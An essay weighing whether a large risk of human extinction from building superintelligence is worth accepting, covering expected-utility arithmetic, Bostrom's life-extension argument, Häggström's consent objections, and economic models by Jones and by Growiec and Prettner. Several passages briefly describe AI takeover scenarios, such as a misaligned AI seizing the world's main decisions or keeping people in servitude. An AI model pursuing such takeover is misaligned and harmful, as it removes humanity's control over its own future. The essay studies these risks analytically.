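# Can a near coin-flip risk of human extinction be accepted for the sake of a better future?

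## The gamble and how to judge it

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence that outperforms people at nearly all mental work, and some of the people building it think it could kill everyone. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". A common defence of carrying on is that the good outcome would be very good, with cures for most diseases and far longer lives.

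In its simplest form, the choice is whether to accept a probability p that everyone dies in exchange for a much better future if they survive. If we refuse, the world continues on its current course, with its ordinary deaths and other dangers. We call this choice the gamble and the result of refusing it the baseline.

Neither Hubinger's figure nor Amodei's is close to one half. A coin flip is harder to justify than a one-in-ten risk. Anyone who would accept the coin flip should also accept the smaller risk for the same prize, but someone who rejects the coin flip might still accept the smaller risk.

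### The arithmetic

The usual starting point is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who thinks rain is 60% likely. She rates walking dry with an umbrella at 5, getting wet at 0, and walking dry with her hands free at 10. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it. If she instead rates the same outcomes at 4, 2 and 8, their order is unchanged, but leaving the umbrella is now worth 4.4 and taking it only 4. The choice therefore depends on how much better one outcome is than another, as well as on their order.

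For the gamble, set the value of refusing at 1, the value of extinction at 0 and the value of the good future at V. Accepting is then worth

p × 0 + (1 − p) × V = (1 − p)V

and refusing is worth 1. Accepting is at least as good as refusing when (1 − p)V is 1 or more, which is to say when

p ≤ 1 − 1/V.

The right-hand side is the break-even risk, the highest probability of extinction at which accepting is no worse than refusing. A coin flip is worth taking only if V is above 2.

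| Value of the good future (V) | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| 1.02 | 2% |
| 1.33 | 25% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 99% |

Most of the rise in the break-even risk occurs by the time the good future is ten times as valuable as the baseline. Making that future ten times better again raises the break-even risk by only nine percentage points.

This arithmetic assumes that the chooser is risk-neutral, caring about a gamble's average value but not its spread. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, the economist Tyler Cowen put a nearly identical case to Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Cowen described a game with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth and a 49% chance that it all disappears. V is 2 and p is 0.49, so playing is worth 1.02, compared with 1 for not playing. Bankman-Fried felt strongly that a utilitarian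 should be risk-neutral about social welfare, and he did not turn the game down.

Cowen then asked about playing the game repeatedly. After ten rounds, the chance that anything remains is 0.51 to the tenth power, about one in 840. The expected value rises to 1.22 Earths, because the surviving branch holds 1,024 Earths. Bankman-Fried replied that the game might also lead to "an enormously valuable existence". He is right about the arithmetic, and many people will take that as a reason to doubt the rule.

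### What V measures

V is a quantity of utility, not money or years of life. The standard way to measure utility is by the risks a person would take. *Decision Theory* (2015), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

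Under that method, saying that V equals 2 only means that the chooser is indifferent between the baseline and a coin flip between extinction and the good future. So nobody can use the formula to persuade a reluctant person to accept the coin flip, because her reluctance shows that her V is below 2. The philosopher John Broome offers another reading, in which utility measures how good an outcome really is. The value of V is then a claim about the world that people can dispute, and anyone who wants to persuade others to accept the gamble needs a reading of this kind.

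Whichever reading one takes, more of a good thing rarely adds proportionally more value. Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738 that a rich man might sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance at 20,000, but a pauper would be foolish to. Each extra ducat adds less value than the one before, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. The same may be true of years of life. If value went up with the square root of lifespan, a life four times as long would be worth only twice as much, and the coin flip would exactly break even.

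People also care about more than how long they themselves live. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström suspects that the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He has no survey data to support this. But a parent who wants her grandchildren to have children of their own has a stake in the future that a count of her own life-years leaves out.

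Those unborn children also raise the question of whose lives V includes. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) distinguishes two perspectives. A person-affecting view counts only what happens to people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. An impersonal view also counts the value of lives that may or may not come to exist. If humanity went extinct in 2030, a girl who would have been born in 2150 would never exist. The impersonal view counts her whole life as a loss, but the person-affecting view does not, because there is nobody to suffer that loss.

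### What the simple form leaves out

Refusing the gamble also carries risks, so the value of 1 assigned to it may be too high. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, and that humanity faces dangers from other technologies whether or not anyone builds advanced AI. Suppose that the 1 stands for a future in which humanity survives without the gamble, and that refusing carries a 10% chance of extinction from some other cause. Refusing is then worth 0.9, and with V at 2, the break-even risk rises from 50% to 55%. That shift is modest, but a higher estimate of the risk from refusing would make it larger.

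Setting extinction at 0 is harmless in itself, because the zero of a utility scale is a free choice, like the zero on a thermometer. But it can give the wrong break-even risk if V is measured from a different zero. Suppose someone rates futures by how well the people in them live, with the baseline at 1 and the good future at 3. If extinction were 0, her break-even risk would be two thirds. But she thinks extinction is worse than 0 on this scale, because it involves eight billion deaths and the end of every project people care about, and she puts it at −3. The break-even risk is the gain from winning divided by the whole distance between the best and worst outcomes, which for her is (3 − 1) / (3 + 3), or one third. This is half the earlier figure, although her rating of the good future is the same.

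A further question is how well p is known. Decision theorists speak of risk when the probabilities are known and of uncertainty when they are unknown or only partly known. An engineer with long records of how often a component fails faces risk, while one guessing at the failure rate of a new type of component faces uncertainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), strictly only dice, coins and the like are clear cases of known probability, and treating any other probability as known is a simplification.

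Estimates of p for AI vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, who founded the company AMI Labs, thinks it far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. They may be estimating different events, since some people use "doom" for literal extinction and others for the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control, which fall under the broader term "existential catastrophe". The formula gives no answer to a chooser with a V of 2 who can say only that p lies between 20% and 70%, because she should accept at the low end of that range and refuse at the high end.

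People have had to choose in this condition before. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, but in their 1946 report they still called further work on the subject "highly desirable".

Finally, the simple form leaves out timing. It compares accepting the gamble now with refusing it forever, but Bostrom argues that the real decision is when to accept. If V is 3 and p is one half, accepting today is worth 1.5, which is better than never accepting. If ten years of safety research would reduce p to 20%, accepting then would be worth 2.4, minus whatever is lost by waiting. Accepting today would therefore be a mistake if that loss is less than 0.9.

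### The Faust parameter

The break-even risk resembles the "Faust parameter", which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined in *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023. A person's Faust parameter is the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, as far as those have answers. Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote that his own parameter "might be as high as 0.02".

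His reason was curiosity about what came before the Big Bang and why there is anything at all. He thought that a machine clever enough to be terrifying could also help answer those questions. At 2%, the formula gives a V of about 1.02, so for Aaronson those answers would add about a fiftieth to the value of the baseline. The 2% covers only the value of knowledge, so it can't serve as his limit for a prize that includes cures and longer lives.

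In early March, Aaronson explained that the 2% was the most risk he would accept, after readers took it for a forecast. When pressed for a forecast, he wrote in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that the race to build generative AI had about a 2% chance of playing a central part in human extinction. He gave a similar or perhaps higher chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity, and he had thought the century's risk of existential catastrophe was well above 2% even before AI. This argument differs from the one based on curiosity, because if AI is about as likely to prevent human extinction as to cause it, the case for going ahead hardly needs a large V.

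Any limit a person sets on acceptable risk has to cover the whole undertaking. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, warns against applying it afresh to every new model. If a developer allows a 2% risk for each release, the chance of survival falls below one half by the thirty-fifth.

### Who is choosing, and for whom

So far we have not specified who "the chooser" is. The same p and V can describe three different decisions, and an answer to one does not carry over to the others.

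*Is it rational for one person to risk their own life?* Bostrom compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to heart surgery. The patient may die during surgery, but without it the disease will kill him within months, and success would give him many more years. If he values those years enough, he can sensibly accept terrible odds. The comparison counts against the idea that a high chance of death is always irrational to accept, but it involves only one patient, who consents to the risk himself.

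*Is it rational for a planner to choose the gamble for everyone?* A planner has to combine many people's values into a single V, but utilities measured by each person's own choices have no common unit. Suppose they did, and that half of humanity had a V of 3 while the other half, content with life as it is, had a V of 1.2. The average would be 2.1, so a planner who maximises the average would accept a coin flip, even though the second half would refuse any extinction risk above 17%.

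*Is it morally permissible for a private party to impose the gamble on everyone else?* In a purely utilitarian calculation, this is not a separate question because, as *Risk Ethics* notes, exposing oneself to a danger for some advantage is morally no different from exposing another person to it. Many moral philosophers think the two do differ morally. Kristin Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, contrasts the danger from eating saturated fat, which people largely choose, with the danger from a liquefied gas plant, which others tend to impose on them, and she finds the second more open to dispute.

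Häggström illustrates this question with a taxi ride. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, and you of course decline.

He lists three differences between the driver and an AI company releasing a powerful new model: nobody knows the probability of catastrophe, the stakes are vastly larger, and the company has not asked the people it puts at risk. He argues that all three call for more restraint than the driver owes. The point about stakes is weaker than it looks, because if the gain and the loss grow by the same factor, the break-even risk stays the same. The driver's offer is absurd because the prize is tiny. Set against forty more years of life, five minutes would justify a risk of about one in four million, and the driver proposes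 one in a hundred. Defenders of AI development say that their prize is enormous, and the taxi example gives no reason to doubt that. But the driver does ask his passengers first, and a larger V would not excuse him from asking.

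## The case for accepting: longer and better lives for people now alive

Bostrom makes the most detailed argument that a large risk of extinction could be worth taking, in the 2026 working paper that compares building superintelligence to heart surgery. He counts only the interests of people who already exist. He points out that they are all going to die anyway, most within a few decades, and that superintelligence might change that.

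### Surgery or Russian roulette

Critics of AI development, including Yampolskiy, have likened it to Russian roulette. A player with one bullet in six chambers runs a 17% risk of death, but stays healthy if he refuses to play. Bostrom thinks this comparison misrepresents the alternative to taking the risk. In his analogy, a heart patient has only months to live without an operation. The patient's risk of dying on any given day is small but accumulates, whereas surgery concentrates a large risk in one afternoon. If he would live six months untreated and ten years after a successful operation, the operation raises his life expectancy at any risk of death below 95%.

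The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". That is true of each person now alive, but humanity would carry on because people have children. A patient who dies in surgery leaves behind his family and his country, whereas if superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left. The surgery comparison therefore works only if one counts just the lives of existing people, as Bostrom does in this paper.

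Much of the paper is about how long to delay superintelligence, as a patient might delay an operation to wait for a better surgeon. But Bostrom begins with a simpler choice between launching it immediately and never launching it.

### From 40 years to 1,400

Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom estimates that the average person has 40 more years to live if nobody builds superintelligence. If someone builds it and it goes well, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, which is 0.05% to 0.08% a year. If the risk never rises with age, average remaining life is one divided by the annual risk, or about 1,400 years at 0.07%. Bostrom calls this figure conservative because superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents, infections and suicides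 that kill young people now.

Let p be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching gives the average person (1 − p) × 1,400 years, and never launching gives 40. Launching therefore raises life expectancy when

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that 1 − p must be more than 40/1,400, or about 0.029. The break-even risk is 97%. In the terms used earlier, V is 35. A coin flip gives each person 700 years on average, more than 17 times what they would otherwise have.

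Bostrom's general formula also covers the quality of life. Write m₀ for the annual risk of death without superintelligence and m₁ for the risk after a successful launch, and write q₀ and q₁ for how good a year of life is in each case. Refusing is worth q₀/m₀, the quality of each year times the number of years, and success is worth q₁/m₁. Accepting and refusing are equally good when (1 − p) × q₁/m₁ = q₀/m₀, so the break-even risk is

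1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

If life after a successful launch were twice as good as life today, the break-even risk would rise only from 97.1% to 98.6%, because the extra years alone already bring it close to 100%.

### If the prize is smaller

Bostrom also works out what happens if superintelligence adds only 20 years to lifespan, perhaps because nobody finds a way to treat ageing itself.

| Remaining life after success | Quality of life compared with today | Break-even risk |
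|---|---|---|
| 60 years | the same | 33.3% |
| 60 years | 2 times as good | 66.7% |
| 60 years | 10 times as good | 93.3% |
| 1,400 years | the same | 97.1% |
| 1,400 years | 2 times as good | 98.6% |
| 1,400 years | 10 times as good | 99.7% |

If surviving a coin flip gives people 60 years of life at today's quality, accepting it is worth 30 years on average, which is less than the 40 they would have by refusing. If those 60 years are also twice as good, they count as 120, and accepting is worth 60, which is more than refusing. The coin flip breaks even if survival brings the equivalent of 80 years at today's quality, such as 60 years that are a third better than ours.

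Nobody knows which of these gains survivors would get, but when every year counts equally, even a small chance of the larger one can be enough to justify the coin flip. Suppose survivors have a 3% chance of living 1,400 years and a 97% chance of gaining no extra years. Their average is then about 81 years, and the coin flip just passes. The average is the same if the treatment certainly works but only 3% of survivors get it. So the objection that long life would go to a few rich people, however likely it is to be true, does not rule out the coin flip on this way of counting.

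Medicine might also lengthen lives without superintelligence, which would make refusing more attractive. If people had a 10% chance of reaching the 1,400-year lifespan anyway, the break-even risk would fall to 87%. The coin flip would stop being worth taking only if that chance reached about 49%, because refusing would then offer nearly the same odds of a long life without the risk of extinction. Bostrom accepts that an anti-ageing breakthrough achieved without superintelligence would be a good reason to delay superintelligence considerably, though he does not estimate how likely one is.

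Survival could also turn out badly. Bostrom's p covers only extinction, and he notes that a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals conflict with ours, might not kill everyone. He concludes that the tolerable probability of misalignment could be higher than that of extinction, perhaps as high as 100%. But his formula assigns a positive quality to life after the launch. People kept in permanent servitude by a machine or its owners might have lives worse than death, and extending those lives would make the outcome worse. To account for that possibility, the sum needs a third outcome with a value below zero.

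The average of 40 years also leaves out differences in age, which would lead people to disagree about how much risk to accept. If success brings 1,400 years, age hardly matters, since even a child with 70 years left has a break-even risk of 95%. If it brings only 20 extra years, her break-even risk is 22%, while that of a man with five years left is 80%. This conflict leads Bostrom to argue that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch.

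### Whether the thousandth year is worth as much as the fortieth

The calculation so far treats 1,400 years of life as exactly 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom doubts that most people value their lives this way. He writes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, and that people might still refuse if winning also brought an extra $10,000 or one more year of life. Someone who valued every year equally would be indifferent to the original coin flip and would accept it with the extra year.

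To allow for this, Bostrom borrows a standard function from economics in which the value of x years is proportional to x to the power (1 − γ). Gamma (γ) measures how quickly extra years lose value. When it is zero, every year counts the same. The health economics estimates he draws on put γ between 0.15 and 0.35, and he uses 0.26 as his central figure, which makes 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40.

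He applies this curvature to the question of when to launch. He does not apply it by itself to the simple choice between launching now and never, but the calculation is short. The break-even risk becomes

1 − (40/1,400)^(1 − γ),

which gives the following results.

| γ | Value of 1,400 years compared with 40 | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 times | 97% |
| 0.26 | 13.9 times | 93% |
| 0.5 | 5.9 times | 83% |
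| 0.8 | 2.04 times | 51% |
| 0.9 | 1.43 times | 30% |

A coin-flip risk of extinction stops being worth accepting once γ exceeds about 0.8, the point at which 1,400 years of life are worth only twice as much as 40. That threshold is about three times Bostrom's central figure for γ and more than twice the top of his range, so on the published estimates the risk is worth accepting by a wide margin.

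Those estimates fit poorly with his remark about doubling one's remaining life, however. A person with a γ of 0.26 would accept up to a 40% risk of instant death for the doubling, close to the coin flip that Bostrom expects most people to refuse. At a γ of 0.8, she would accept about one in eight. If the function is correct, anyone who would refuse a one-in-eight risk of dying today to double their remaining years should also refuse the coin flip for 1,400 years. Many people would probably refuse the one-in-eight risk, but some of them would be thinking of their children or an unfinished project, and we could learn little from their refusal about how much they value a distant year of life.

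Whatever the exact function, if nothing else is at stake, a person should refuse the coin flip when the 40 years she already expects are worth more to her than the following 1,360 put together. Some people do think that a life can be complete. Bostrom describes a "full cup" view, on which it is bad to die before about seventy but not much better to live far beyond it. He suspects that people hold this view because old age now tends to bring illness, loneliness and lost abilities, all of which rejuvenation might cure. He also cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues, in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence against a cut-off at seventy, but much weaker evidence about the value of a ninth century of life, since the patients were thinking about a single year.

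A person might also care less about later years simply because they are later. Bostrom tries a discount of 3% a year, at which a year of life a century from now counts about a twentieth as much as a year today. With this discount, the 40 years count as 18 and the 1,400 as only 33, so V drops to 1.8 and the break-even risk falls from 97% to 44%. This is a far larger drop than the curvature causes, and it makes a 50% risk too high to accept. Likewise, in Bostrom's model, the best choice at that discount is never to launch if the risk is 50%, quality of life would not improve, and there is no prospect of making the technology safer.

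If life after success is twice as good as today, the break-even risk rises back to 72%, and adding the curvature of 0.26 lowers it to 61%. With the discount, better years determine whether the coin flip is acceptable, although they made almost no difference to the undiscounted sum. At these settings, it becomes unacceptable once γ exceeds about 0.46, which is still above Bostrom's range but no longer far above it. Someone who sees no reason to value a year less merely because it is distant can ignore the discount and keep the higher figures.

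### Children, and the wish for the world to go on

Häggström objects that nearly all of Bostrom's calculations assume people care only about their own well-being, which is not true of most people. He cares about future generations, for example, and these calculations leave out that concern. A defender of Bostrom might reply that people are confused about what they want, and that a very long life would be good for them whether or not they would choose it. Häggström calls this paternalism. He does not oppose every kind of paternalism, but he rejects one that offers people radical life extension at a 95% risk of killing everyone.

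If V only records people's choices, their refusal is enough to decide against launching. If V measures how good the outcome would be for them, they can be wrong to refuse, but whoever launches anyway has to defend overruling them.

Bostrom thinks people's concerns for their relatives roughly cancel out when deciding how long to delay superintelligence. A grandmother might want to delay it for the sake of her grandchildren, who have time to wait, but they might want to hurry for her sake. Concern for living relatives also makes little difference to the choice between building it now and never building it, because the relatives stand to gain long lives too. For a mother with 40 years left who cares as much about her daughter's remaining 70 years as about her own life, the break-even risk is still 96% if both could live to 1,400.

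The wish for humanity to continue is another matter, because only extinction would frustrate it. Suppose a woman values her own remaining life at 1, and on top of her own death she counts the end of humanity as a loss of D. Extinction then has a value of −D instead of 0, so the break-even risk is

(V − 1) / (V + D),

and she should refuse the coin flip when D is greater than V − 2. If V is 35, she would have to mind the end of humanity 33 times as much as the loss of her own remaining life. But if V is 2.6, which is what Bostrom's discount, doubled quality and curvature give together, minding it about 0.6 times as much is enough. People who would give up a good part of their own lives so that the world could go on are not unusual, and on the more cautious figures they should refuse the coin flip. They need no theory about the value of unborn people to do so, since the wish is their own.

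### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

In a footnote, Bostrom says that p can also stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies at launch. On that reading, the sum favours acts that almost everyone would call atrocities. Suppose a machine would certainly kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and give each of the survivors 1,400 years. The average is 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, which is more than 40, so the sum favours switching the machine on. The case is stronger still for a machine that kills half of humanity and gives each of the others 1,400 years, because the average is then 700 years.

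The objection is stronger for anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future. After the machine has killed half of humanity, the survivors can have children and rebuild. The coin flip gives each person the same chance of a long life, but it has a 50% chance of leaving nobody alive. Someone who cares about that future therefore has a reason to think the coin flip worse than the massacre, and if she rejects the massacre, she seems bound to reject the coin flip too.

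One reply is that the coin flip is fairer, because it treats everyone alike, while the machine kills some people and gives the rest fourteen centuries to live. But when the coin flip goes badly, it achieves this equality only by killing the people the machine would have spared, which seems a poor reason to prefer it. A better reply is that deliberately killing people is worse than taking a risk that they will die. Most of us accept this distinction when we allow driving and forbid murder. But the distinction depends on how the deaths come about, which a sum of expected years doesn't measure.

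Bostrom concludes only that very high risks can be worth incurring "in terms of quality-adjusted life expectancy". The machine is consistent with that claim, since it would also raise average life expectancy, but it shows that raising the average is not enough to make an act permissible.

### What Bostrom takes the result to be

Whether Bostrom himself takes that step is in dispute. Häggström reads the paper as mostly favouring rushing ahead. This surprised him, because Bostrom's earlier work had stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Bostrom states openly that he is leaving them out and will take them up in later work. Häggström calls this statement "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom answer objections to the conclusion by saying he was only tracing what follows from one moral perspective. Häggström thinks a researcher is still responsible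 for which perspective he chooses to publish first.

When Bostrom posted the paper online, he opened by warning readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, and added that anyone who wants to know which timeline is best all things considered would have to weigh other important factors. He also writes in the paper that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Yet he condenses the findings into a practical motto, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards the capability and perhaps pausing before full deployment. In the abstract, he names the person-affecting stance in one sentence and writes in the next that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", so a hurried reader could easily remember the conclusion and forget the stance.

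It seems fair to treat the 97% as a conditional result, as Bostrom does. It is the risk a person should accept if they care only about the expected length of existing people's lives and believe the estimate of 1,400 years. Häggström's complaint about consent is harder to answer. Bostrom's argument rests on a comparison with surgery, and a surgeon asks the patient before operating, but Häggström points out that Bostrom never mentions asking anyone.

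## What economic models say about the acceptable risk

Most of the benefit in Bostrom's calculation comes from extra years of life. Economists have also asked how much risk would be worth taking for extra wealth. Charles Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, supposes that AI could raise economic growth to 10% a year, but with a one-time chance of killing everyone. American incomes have grown by about 2% a year for the past 150 years. At 10%, they would double every seven years instead of every 35.

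*The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper by the Stanford University economist Jones, models a single planner who decides whether to accept the risk, aiming to maximise the total wellbeing of everyone alive now and later. If the planner refuses, consumption per person keeps growing at 2% a year, and everybody has a 1% chance of dying each year. If the planner accepts, either everyone dies at once or growth rises permanently to 10%.

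### What a year of life is worth

The planner has to weigh goods against survival, so Jones needs to know how much people value being alive compared with the things they buy. Economists usually estimate this from small, everyday risks. Suppose 10,000 workers each want an extra $1,000 to do a job that will kill one of them on average. Together they want $10 million for one expected death, and economists call this amount the value of a statistical life.

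Jones values the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left at $10 million, or $250,000 per year of life. That is roughly six times annual consumption per person, which is about $40,000.

He also needs to know how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. The parameter γ measures this, as it does for years of life in Bostrom's function. If γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much.

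Set extinction at 0 and today's consumption, c, at 1. The functions that make a year of life worth six years of consumption are then

- 6 + log c, for γ = 1
- 7 − 1/c, for γ = 2
- 6.5 − 1/(2c²), for γ = 3.

| Consumption compared with today | Utility, γ = 1 | Utility, γ = 2 | Utility, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 times | 6.69 | 6.5 | 6.38 |
| 10 times | 8.30 | 6.9 | 6.495 |
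| 55 times | 10.01 | 6.98 | 6.4998 |
| unlimited | no limit | 7 | 6.5 |

### From one in three to one in fifty

The planner adds up these utilities over the whole future. Each later year counts for about 2% less than the one before, half of it because people may have died and half because the planner is impatient. With logarithmic utility and growth at rate g, the total comes to

6/0.02 + g/0.02².

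Refusing is therefore worth 300 + 50 = 350, and surviving with 10% growth is worth 300 + 250 = 550. That makes V about 1.57 and the break-even risk 36%. Jones's table gives 35% because he uses a γ of 1.01.

He reaches a similar figure in a simpler model, in which a planner decides how long to run an AI that carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. With logarithmic utility, the planner runs it for 40 years, accepting a 33% total risk of extinction to make everyone 55 times richer. But if the annual risk is 2%, the planner never switches it on.

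When γ is 2, the total is

7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + g),

so refusing is worth 325 and surviving with 10% growth is worth about 342. V falls to 1.05 and the break-even risk to 4.9%. When γ is 3, it is 1.9%. Jones (2025), in slides for *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, puts the limit at "2% or less" for both. The lower figure for a γ of 2 probably comes from a later version of the model, which separates people's impatience about their own lives from the weight society gives to later generations.

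### Why unlimited wealth hardly helps

Going from a γ of 1 to a γ of 2 makes such a difference because utility then has a ceiling. Let v be the value of a year of life today, which is 6. For any γ above 1, the most utility that a year of unlimited consumption can provide is v + 1/(γ − 1). So even if the gamble made everyone infinitely rich overnight, the good future would be worth no more than

V = 1 + 1/((γ − 1)v)

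times a future at today's standard of living. The break-even risk could not be higher than

1 / (1 + (γ − 1)v),

which is one in seven when γ is 2, and one in thirteen when γ is 3.

Even these limits are too generous, because people would get richer without AI. To account for this, Jones multiplies them by

1 / (1 + (γ − 1)g₀/r),

where g₀ is the ordinary growth rate and r is the rate at which later years lose weight. Both are 2%, so the extra factor is a half when γ is 2 and a third when γ is 3. The limits fall to 7.1% and 2.6%. Tom Houlden's *The AI Dilemma* (2024), an extension of Jones's work, likewise found that adding ordinary growth to the simpler model weakens the case for taking high risks.

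In Jones's formula, unlimited wealth can justify a coin flip only if γ is below about 1.13. If γ is 1 or less, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds that unappealing and notes that much of economics uses a γ above 1. Rejecting a function because it has absurd implications is reasonable, but anyone who chooses γ for that reason can't then use the resulting low limits on acceptable risk as independent evidence against gambling.

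### Extra years instead of extra goods

Jones finds that the planner will accept far more risk if AI also halves the annual chance of death from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
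| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With lower mortality, each later year loses 1.5% of its weight instead of 2%. This makes the future worth a third more even if nobody gets richer, so V is 4/3 and the break-even risk is 25%. The break-even risk is only slightly higher when γ is 2 or 3, so nearly all of the acceptable risk comes from longer lives. With a γ of 2, becoming ten times richer adds 0.9 to the utility of a year, while living another year adds at least 6.

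Hall and Jones (2007) had used the same reasoning to explain why health takes up a growing share of spending. A rich person gains much less from a third car than from another year of life. Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, applied this reasoning to dangerous technologies. As people get richer, the value of life may rise faster than consumption, so a society might sensibly choose slower growth for safety, and in some cases no growth.

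Like Bostrom's calculation, Jones's model treats a one-in-ten chance of extinction as no worse than the death of a tenth of the population. He notes that many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and taking their view into account could lower the acceptable risk.

### A much stricter planner

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a planner should accept almost no risk of human extinction. They consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people, and describe two routes to extinction. In one, the AI takes over the world's main decisions with goals that conflict with human flourishing, and people die out immediately. In the other, its goals are good at first but it cannot correct them when circumstances change, and extinction comes later.

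If p₁ is the chance that such AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over, p₃ that its goals are wrong from the start, and p₄ that it cannot correct good ones, the probability of doom is

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If each of these chances is 50%, the total risk is 19%. One of their illustrations uses 70%, 90%, 40% and 60%, which gives 48%, close to the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of about 50%. The 48% allows for a 30% chance that the AI never arrives. If it does arrive, the risk is 68%, so someone who forecasts a 50% chance of doom may think that building the AI carries a considerably higher risk.

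Growiec and Prettner assume that growth can explode only if AI takes over, because human decision-makers would otherwise slow it down. Without a takeover, growth is 1.75% a year, and with one it could reach 20% to 30%, the historical pace of improvement in computing. In their preferred case, γ is 1.5, growth reaches 30%, and each year counts 3% less than the one before. The planner would then build the AI only if the risk of immediate extinction were below 0.28%. If extinction were certain to follow eventually, the planner would build it only if extinction were at least 196 years away. If the danger kept rising as people grew richer, the planner would never build it.

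The 0.28% depends heavily on the subsistence level used in the calibration. Their utility function falls to zero when consumption reaches subsistence, and their published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much. The ratio appears to compare annual consumption in dollars with a subsistence level of one dollar a year. It puts people today within half a percent of the maximum possible utility, so extra wealth can add almost nothing. It also makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, whereas Jones's figure is six. With Jones's figure and all other settings unchanged, the break-even risk would be about 16%, which is nearly sixty times higher but still well short of a coin flip.

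### Paying to make the gamble safer

Growiec and Prettner also ask what people would pay to remove the risk if the AI were coming anyway. They use logarithmic utility, which makes the planner more willing to gamble. Even so, with 30% growth, the average person would permanently give up 87.5% of her consumption to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

A person living on an eighth of her consumption would find it very hard at first, but at 30% growth, consumption rises eightfold in about seven years. After that, she would be seven years behind where she would otherwise have been. Under the same assumptions, she would accept up to a 45% risk of extinction if the only alternative were ordinary growth. So accepting a large risk doesn't mean she would leave it that large if money could reduce it.

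In a 2025 paper on spending, Jones makes a similar case without giving any weight to future generations. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per head. Across a wide range of assumptions, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged about 8% of GDP a year, but in a third of Jones's simulations it was zero, mainly because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

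### Who gets the gains, and who decides

These models give everyone the same share of the new wealth. If only a tenth of people became infinitely rich and the rest stayed as they are, average utility with a γ of 2 would rise from 6 to 6.1 instead of 7. Leaving ordinary growth aside, the highest risk that unlimited wealth could justify would drop from 14% to 1.6%. When utility has a ceiling, enormous gains for a few people cannot make up for everyone else's risk. Bostrom's sum counted every extra year in full, so it could justify the coin flip even if only 3% of survivors got the long lives.

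An extra $1,000 matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, and *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, published by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports Jones's suggestion that poorer countries might accept more risk than rich ones. His function supports this up to a point, since with a γ of 2, someone living on about $11,400 a year would accept a coin flip for unlimited wealth. But it also values life on $5,700 a year at zero, the same as being dead. Billions of people live on less than that and want to go on living. We therefore can't use a function fitted to average Americans to determine how much risk the world's poor would accept.

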